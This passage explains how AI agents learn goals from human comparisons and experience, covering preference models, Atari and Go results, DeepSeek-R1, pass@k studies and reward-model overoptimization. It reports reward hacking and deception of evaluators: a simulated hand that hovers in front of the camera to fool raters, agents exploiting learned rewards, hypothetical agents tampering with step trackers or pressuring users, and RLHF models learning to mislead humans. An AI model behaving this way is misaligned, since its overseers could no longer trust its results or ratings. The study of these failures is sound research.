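Here P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the reward, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

The test area contains no lava, so whichever reward Alice writes, the weight on lava is multiplied by zero for every route and drops out of the formula. If the robot's beliefs about lava were independent of its beliefs about other terrain, the written reward leaves its beliefs about lava unchanged. As with Enduro, the robot cannot use evidence to distinguish between two goals if that evidence is equally likely under both.

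Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot sample goals Alice might have had and cautiously choose its route as if the least favorable one were true. In simulated maps that were 5% lava, this robot drove into lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also did better when it had no lava sensor, only raw readings that were different for lava than for familiar terrain. Both robots had more trouble when Alice had defined her reward using a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

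The cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like an unexpected pot of gold. Inverse reward design can detect that part of the specification is missing but cannot fill it in. The researchers expect the robot will need to ask the designer further questions.

### Asking which clip is better

Alice may not be able to answer such questions with numbers. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes that designers know their true reward only implicitly. Christiano and colleagues' method suits such cases because it requires people only to recognize good behaviour.

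A person watches two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. An answer takes about three to five seconds. The researchers found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. The researchers used clips instead of single frames because a viewer needs a moment to understand what is happening.

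To predict these answers, the reward model gives a number r̂ to each step of a clip, and the numbers in clip σ add up to a total R̂(σ). The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is:

$$\hat P\left[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2\right] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952 as a way to derive scores from pairwise comparisons. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. If clip 1 has a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1, the model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 give the same prediction.

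Training adjusts the network to make the actual answers as probable as possible, by minimizing this loss over all the recorded comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, m \log \hat p + (1 - m) \log (1 - \hat p)\,\right]$$

Here p̂ is the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1, and m records the actual answer: 1 for clip 1, 0 for clip 2 and one half for a tie. If the person can't compare the clips, the system leaves the pair out. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the network more.

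People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. If the two clips' totals were 10 points apart, a single slip would produce a loss of about 10 and could distort the model. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 5% and limits the loss from a slip to about 3.

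The whole system repeats three processes, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and a policy-gradient method adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person. It favours pairs on which several reward models, each trained on a different sample of the answers, disagree most.
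3. The reward models train on all the answers they have, or on the latest 3,000 in the Atari games.

As the agent improves, it produces new behaviour for people to judge, and their answers refine the reward.

Exploration left open whether the agent in Enduro should pass other cars or keep level with them, but a comparison can settle this. Suppose clip 1 shows the agent passing another car and clip 2 shows it keeping level with one. If 10% of answers are random, someone who wants the agent to pass will choose clip 1 with probability 0.95, and someone who wants it to keep level will do so with probability 0.05. One answer therefore shifts the odds between these two goals by a factor of 19.

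In the actual experiment, teaching the agent to keep level with other cars took about 1,300 comparisons, because the reward model had no list of two goals to choose between and had to learn from the images what the person cared about. The trained agent stayed almost exactly even with the other cars for much of each attempt, though changes in the background confused it.

### Results, and a hand-written rival

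Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Comparisons from people ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as those from a program that could read the real reward.

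Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. The agents improved at most of the games and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but the Q*bert agent never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of that game are hard to judge. People spent between half an hour and five hours on each task, and the results with human comparisons come from a single run per task.

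The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no ready-made reward existed. One of them compared about 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot meanwhile practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. If all the clips were different, the person watched about 45 minutes of that practice, or roughly 1%. The answers carried at most about 900 bits and did not specify which joint to move when, which the robot learned through practice.

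For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick:

$$r = \text{backward roll} \times \left(1 + 0.3 \times \text{height} + 0.1 \times \text{joint power} + 0.05 \times \text{backward slide}\right)$$

The robot trained on this formula also did a backflip, but OpenAI describes it as much less elegant. The formula uses quantities that a simulator can easily measure, none of which is about landing well. The person comparing clips could take the landing into account without defining it. The evidence is only one trick, which the researchers judged by eye, but it shows that recognizing a goal can take less time than writing it down.

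On two of the tasks that already had a reward, human answers produced better results than answers based on that reward. In Ant, a walking task for a four-legged robot, the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. The official reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus helped less. In Enduro, an agent that drives at random hardly ever passes a car, so it can learn little from the score. People tended to favour any progress towards passing, which gave the agent smaller steps to learn.

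These people supplied tactics along with the goal. Standing upright is a good way for a robot to start walking, and a driver passes a car by first catching up with it. The experiments therefore support premise 4, but they also show that answers meant to specify a goal can help in other ways.

### A clear goal and no way to reach it

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) separated these two kinds of help more cleanly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games, with and without demonstrations from an expert game tester. In most runs, a program compared the clips and always chose the one that earned more points, so its choices conveyed the goal without errors and offered no tactics.

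When demonstrations were available, the agent first learned to imitate them, then trained on the learned reward. In some runs, the system also automatically labelled clips from the demonstrations as better than clips of the agent's early play. The table shows average scores after training with 6,800 comparisons from the program, and its last column comes from runs that also used the automatic labels.

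| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even though the program that answered them was always right. A comparison can only rank what the agent has already done. An agent that wanders the first room of Montezuma's Revenge produces pairs of clips in which it never scores, and the program labels each pair a tie. Even a perfect reward model would not have solved this, because the agent would still have had to reach the key before it could earn any reward for doing so.

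Demonstrations helped the agent start making progress in Montezuma's Revenge, but it still scored less than a tenth of the demonstrator's average. An agent with the same demonstrations and access to the real score reached 4,640, so most of the remaining gap was not due to errors in the learned reward. In Enduro, where the demonstrator drove poorly, the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance.

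The Enduro results also depended heavily on the learner. The 2017 and 2018 agents both had an accurate source of information about the goal, but only the 2018 agent learned to pass cars. It used a different learning algorithm and reached a score of 1,400 with 3,400 comparisons and no demonstrations, while the 2017 agent scored zero after 5,500 comparisons from a program that read the score.

A learner can therefore know the goal without knowing how to reach it, and premise 4 can be true of a task on which comparisons achieve nothing.

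### How a learned reward goes wrong

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. Because these early clips captured only part of the goal, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

Ibarz and colleagues found that a well-trained reward model can fail in the same way. They stopped updating the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than the original. Its predicted reward rose while its actual score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the model overrated and people were no longer comparing clips of that behaviour with something better.

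When people kept making comparisons throughout training, the researchers saw such exploitation only temporarily, and they concluded that continuing feedback prevents it in Atari games. For this to work, people must be able to see the problem in a clip, and OpenAI had already reported a robot that only appeared to grasp objects.

Some failures came from people's attempts to help. The human judges in the 2018 study were supposed to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they often rewarded what looked like good play. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, although the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes missed the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

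Hitting the ball is a good tactic for scoring, but a reward model treats every comparison as information about the goal, so it rewarded hits for their own sake. The judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating the approved movements without making progress. Feedback that favors intermediate steps had worked in Ant and in the 2017 Enduro experiment, so its value depends on whether the agent can collect the reward for one step without going on to the next.

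Mistakes mattered less. People gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which made little difference in most games but did real harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where informative comparisons are rare. Comparisons also convey little about how much better one outcome is. This is partly why the agent failed to learn to surface in Seaquest, a submarine game, where shooting enemies underwater seemed rewarding enough.

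### Comparisons in language-model training

Developers still train language models with the Bradley-Terry formula used in both Atari papers. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the current version, in which the reward model assigns one number to a whole answer instead of adding up numbers for each step. Developers then train the language model to increase this predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026). A newer alternative, *direct preference optimization*, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

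Some developers have replaced the simple reward model with a language model that reasons before it judges. For its Nemotron models, Nvidia trained one of these judges on human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that such judges generalize better than Bradley-Terry models. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge considers the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each, and ranks them.

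Comparisons are usually only part of the training. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia first used automatically checked rewards across many tasks, then added human feedback to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. For its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia combined the two kinds of reward in one stage. It also trained a separate model mainly on human feedback, including newly collected preferences, and used it as a teacher for conversation.

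DeepSeek has moved further from the 2017 method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer trains a conventional reward model on large numbers of human labels. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, the language model judges answers itself using written rubrics, and training improves both its judging and its answers. The company still uses a small, varied set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar written criteria in several other Chinese models, but notes that developers often document them only in part. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the specification people still write.

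## Agents that learned without human examples

Premise 3 is that people can pass on tactics and expertise with little effort. Some leading researchers accept this but still advise against relying on human knowledge. They argue that it speeds up early learning but later limits how much an agent can improve.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), who proposed the reward hypothesis, describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which always helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from methods that put more computation into search and learning. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it overtake those that can't.

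Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he writes that in practice they tend to, because working on one leaves less time for the other and built-in knowledge makes methods more complicated.

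The essay is mainly about knowledge that researchers build in by hand, whereas a demonstration is data from which a general learning method can extract whatever is useful. The winning speech and vision systems also learned from recordings and photographs that people had made and often labelled. The history is therefore evidence that learning works better than handwritten rules, but it does not show that human examples hold a learner back.

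Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong agent, and that human data cannot contain a theorem nobody has found. They also object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it. An agent that learns from these ratings cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues.

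Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. People can still provide these rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and they expect this report to be more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Their proposal requires no expertise, since nobody has to predict how an unfinished attempt will turn out, but it still relies on people to say whether they like the result.

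### Who chooses the grounded rewards

Many signals could serve as rewards, including heart rates, exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to select and combine them for each user. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would then adjust the combination based on the user's reported satisfaction, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning. The user still sets the goal, as premise 4 requires.

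Steven Byrnes, who works on giving reinforcement learning agents safe goals, agrees that future agents will learn mostly from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that an agent could exploit any of these rewards. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Adjusting the mix of signals does not help if every mix can be exploited, and an agent could also pressure the user into reporting satisfaction.

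Silver and Sutton anticipate this kind of worry. They suggest that people could correct a bad reward step by step as they notice its effects, but concede that this does not guarantee a good outcome. Byrnes predicts, without experimental evidence, that such corrections will work for some time and then fail once agents can foresee them and plan around them. Milder failures, however, do not require foresight. The boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners was also maximizing a signal from its environment.

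### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known test of whether an agent needs human tactics. The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate people from 100,000 games by top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). It then played against itself for several months of computer time, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. In March 2016, a version called AlphaGo Lee defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

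Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it learned. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, running 1,600 simulations before each move. It usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce this loss, shown here without a term that keeps the weights small:

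$$\text{loss} = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a$$

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's estimate of z. For each move a, p_a is the probability from the network and q_a is the probability from the search. The improved network then guides a stronger search in the next round of games.

The second term lets AlphaGo Zero overcome the scarcity of information in premise 1. A game ends in a single win or loss, but the search labels every position along the way with recommended moves. In DAgger, a human expert provides such labels for the states that the learner reaches. A search can replace the expert in Go because a program can use the rules to calculate the result of any move exactly.

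AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and then beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need about 560 years to play that many. The match does not isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points. A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about 75% of games.

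They also made two fairer comparisons. First, they trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. Then they trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and matched it against AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and network design but also used human games and hand-built features. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11.

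The match against AlphaGo Master does not separate the effect of the human games from that of the hand-built features, but both comparisons fit Sutton's pattern and show that human tactics are unnecessary in Go. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered professionals' standard corner sequences and later chose previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

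Much of this strength came from search. The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the earliest published AlphaGo.

### Games where search is harder

StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, is much harder to search. Players cannot see most of the map, and at each moment they choose from about 10²⁶ possible actions. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which still learned from human games. It first imitated 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to place it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days against a league of other versions of itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play, and finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

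AlphaStar's evenly matched opponents kept its wins and losses informative, but it still had to find sensible strategies in the first place, and the human games helped with that. The example of this one system does not prove that an agent needs human data to learn StarCraft.

Minecraft allows a rougher comparison. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone, smelt iron and dig deep underground. In OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues wanted to train an agent on online videos, but these do not record which keys the player pressed. The researchers paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while a program logged their keystrokes. They used these logs to train a model that infers keystrokes from video, then used that model to label 70,000 hours of online video.

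Training an agent to imitate the labelled videos took nine days on 720 graphics processors. After further training with rewards, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts. An agent that began the same reward training from random play earned almost no reward.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called Dreamer to find diamonds without human video. Dreamer learns to predict what will happen in the game and practises on those predictions. Training ran on a single graphics processor and took up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed.

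People helped Dreamer in other ways. It earned a point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, so designers had written tactics such as making a wooden pickaxe into the reward. The researchers also made blocks break faster and let the agent craft items with single commands, whereas OpenAI's agent used a mouse and keyboard. The projects show that an agent can find diamonds without human video, but comparing them doesn't measure the video's value because the setups differed.

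*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler method to succeed at Montezuma's Revenge, a game at which nearly every agent without a demonstration had failed. The program kept an archive of the situations it had reached. It picked one, restored the saved game from that point, tried random actions and added any new situations to the archive. Because it never had to repeat the whole route by luck, the number of attempts it needed did not multiply with every further step.

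Once Go-Explore had found a high-scoring route, the researchers used that route as the demonstration for training an agent with the backward method of Salimans and Chen. The resulting agents averaged over 43,000 points, compared with 74,500 for the agent that learned from a human recording. The average rose above 650,000 when the researchers programmed Go-Explore to read the character's position, the room and the keys it held, so human knowledge about what to remember still made a large difference.

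### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the text behind it

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. It practised on questions with checkable answers, earning rewards for correct answers and for using the required format, and saw no worked solutions during this stage. Its single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

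For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, supervised training on about 800,000 further examples, and rewards based on human preferences. Accuracy on AIME barely changed, at 79.8%. On AlpacaEval, in which a model judges answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 25% to 88%. DeepSeek-R1 also had more training, so human help alone does not explain the difference. The pattern still fits the division between tactics and specification, since the pleasantness of an answer can't be checked the way a mathematical result can.

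Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards took about 101,000 processor-hours. Pre-training the model it started from took about 2.7 million hours on the same kind of chip and used 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including many explanations, proofs and worked solutions.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without demonstrations only in the final stage of its training. Its initial 15.6% pass rate came from pre-training, and without that almost every attempt would have failed. In Go, by contrast, even random players can finish a game, and one of them always wins.

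Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work and AlphaProof as successes for learning from experience. AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, so nearly all of its data came from experience.

| System | Human examples | What replaced human tactics, or extended them |
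|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Search with exact rules, an evenly matched opponent and millions of games |
| Go-Explore | None | Saved game states to return to |
| Dreamer | None | A learned model of the game and points for 12 milestones |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 games | A league of opponents |
| AlphaProof | About 100,000 proofs | An exact proof checker |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Those in its pre-training text | Pre-training, then automatic checks of answers |

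In all six cases, a program could easily compute the reward, and the agent could fail millions of times without breaking anything. A robot in a dining room has neither advantage, because someone has to decide whether the table looks right, and the robot cannot restore a broken glass to a saved state.

### Whether rewards add new abilities

If pre-training supplies the tactics, reinforcement learning may only make a language model use them more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

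$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model can get better at solving problems on a single try and still solve fewer of them when given many tries. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* with two imaginary models and three problems. Model A solves the problems with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 0.3%, while model B has a 50% chance on each. On a single try, A averages 60% and B 50%. With 256 tries, A averages 85% and B solves practically every problem.

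Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved models' single-try results in mathematics, programming and problems that include images, but the original models caught up and then did better when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. During another training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

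With enough tries, a model may guess a numerical answer by luck, so the researchers read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 school problems and 5 of 6 competition problems. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

*Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the success rate at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model's abilities limit what current reinforcement learning can achieve, whereas distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning.

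Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit of distillation, or training on a stronger model's solutions, to new knowledge. They distilled a small model using only problems it could already solve at least once in 256 tries. It became more accurate on single tries but had no advantage over the original when both got many tries. A version that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 solutions solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 tries, compared with 56.7% for the original. But the researchers' own training set contained at most 30,000 solutions, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference.

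They also found evidence that learning from rewards does more than make a model repeat what it could already write. When they trained the original model on its own correct solutions, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it instead on correct solutions from the version that had learned from rewards raised its accuracy to 74.2%, close to that version's own 74.8%. Reinforcement learning had evidently produced better solutions without increasing the number of problems the model could solve. These experiments used only two models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

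They attribute the lack of new solvable problems to easier questions dominating training, as in the POPE experiments. After reinforcement learning, the model could no longer solve three of the 18 test questions that it had originally solved between one and four times in 256 tries.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, responded with a method aimed at such questions. In each of three rounds, they:

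1. used 256 tries per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve;
2. trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit;
3. applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models became able to solve 226 of the 538 problems they had originally failed, but could no longer solve about 38 others.

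The teacher supplied tactics for around 60 problems per model, so the result supports combining rewards with a small number of examples. It doesn't show that rewards alone let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. One of the paper's comparisons does suggest this, since ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the new method did.

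The test conditions make these figures hard to interpret. A DeepSeek model with strong reasoning training solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 tries, while an older and generally weaker Llama model solved 53.3%. DeepSeek reported 86% for its model on a single try. Something in the test set-up, perhaps a limit on answer length, must have lowered the model's score. Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer under those conditions.

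The dispute is also partly about what counts as a new ability. An agent that acts at random crosses the 20-step cliff walk about once in a million attempts, so it can already succeed by chance, but it doesn't know the way. Likewise, AlphaGo Zero's first random network gave some probability to every winning move. When reinforcement learning makes a very rare solution reliable, the practical gain can be enormous, even if the solution was already possible.

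Nvidia's results with the largest of its *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) models fit the view that imitation has a ceiling. Training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 brought the model close to DeepSeek-R1's performance but not past it. Reinforcement learning, which used about 140,000 processor-hours, then took it past DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Because the solutions came from another model, the ceiling isn't specific to human examples. For its smaller models, Nvidia found in early experiments that training on another model's solutions worked better than reinforcement learning.

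AlphaProof also went beyond the human proofs it started from. Silver and Sutton report that practice with the proof checker led it to solve new problems, and that it proved theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But we can't tell from its success how well it would have done without the human proofs.

### Why companies still pay experts

Companies still buy human examples, which they would have little reason to do if experience could replace those examples everywhere. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that the industry that supplies expert data and practice tasks earns billions of dollars a year. Companies in the industry advertise for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. Each skill requires at least hundreds of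 experts.

Patel gives the same reason as premise 1. Reinforcement learning can find good answers only if the model already has some chance of producing them, and experts' examples create that chance. He adds that models learn from examples far less efficiently than people do. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least about 50,000 times as much. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but self-driving cars have needed thousands of times more data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world as practice.

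The spending shows that developers find expert data worth its price, but it doesn't show that models could never learn without it. Developers also pay for several kinds of information, since Patel mentions experts who write example answers, explain their reasoning and write rubrics. The examples mainly convey tactics, but a rubric for a polished document also has to define "polished", which a model could not learn from practice with Word alone.

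The inefficiency may matter little commercially, because a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Patel thinks this works for common tasks, which developers can cover in advance. He expects more trouble in jobs that regularly present unfamiliar problems, such as software engineering.

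## When an agent is trained to win human approval

Even if an agent's goal has to come from people, the agent shouldn't necessarily maximize their approval. People judge from limited evidence, often in a hurry. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what people want, such as a correct answer, from the rating a person gives in the time available and from the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training aims only to raise the prediction, which may or may not raise the actual rating or give people more of what they want.

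Errors can enter at both steps, and training makes them matter more, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common even when the high score is a mistake. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose a robot clears a table in one of three ways, and a reward model scores a photograph of the room afterwards:

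- The robot carefully stacks the dishes by the sink. This has a true quality of 0.9 and happens 49% of the time.
- It does the same job carelessly. This has a true quality of 0.6 and also happens 49% of the time.
- It shoves the dirty dishes into a cupboard. This has a true quality of 0.4 and happens 2% of the time.

The reward model's score r is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 if no dirty dish is visible. The three scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training turns the initial policy π₀ into a new policy that favours high scores:

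$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

A smaller λ means stronger optimization.

| | Before training | Moderate optimization (λ = 0.1) | Strong optimization (λ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Careless | 49% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| Cupboard | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimization helps because the reward model correctly scores careful work above careless work. Strong optimization with the same reward model leaves the table-clearing worse than before training. The reward model's error about the cupboard did little harm while the robot rarely used the cupboard.

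### The hand in front of the camera

In a grasping experiment that OpenAI reported in 2017, people compared clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to pick up an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, and people mistakenly judged that it was holding the object.

A video clip is flat, so a hand some distance in front of an object can look the same as a hand gripping it. If people can't tell the two apart, a reward model can't learn the difference from their comparisons. Hovering in the right place also takes less skill than gripping, so an agent learning by trial and error will probably find it first. The robot only had to repeat movements that earned a high predicted reward, so it didn't need to know that anyone was watching.

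The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Collecting more comparisons without the lines would only have trained the reward model to repeat the mistake more reliably. But someone had to notice the trick and work out which visual cue was missing. Adding visual cues would also not help with properties the camera couldn't show, such as how firmly the hand was holding on.

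### Over-optimizing a reward model

A reward model adds errors of its own, but measuring them with real people would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare pairs of answers from a language model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

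One way to optimize is *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In one test, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. With 100, its top answer was a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model, however, scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. With 30,000 answers, the reward model's top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The trend is clear only when scores are averaged over many questions.

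To measure how far optimization has moved a policy, Gao and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) from the initial policy, and define the distance d as its square root:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}, \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the initial policy rarely gave. In the table-clearing example, it is 0.32 after moderate optimization and 3.05 after strong optimization. For best-of-n sampling, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

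The average gold score, measured from the initial policy's average, closely followed one of two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α reflects how quickly true quality improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. For illustration, take best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

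| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

True quality peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 in this case. Beyond that point, the reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the model was still improving. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

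Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall in true quality comes mostly from answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, the reward model would keep favouring length after it stopped helping. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any increase in the score would be real, so true quality would keep rising.

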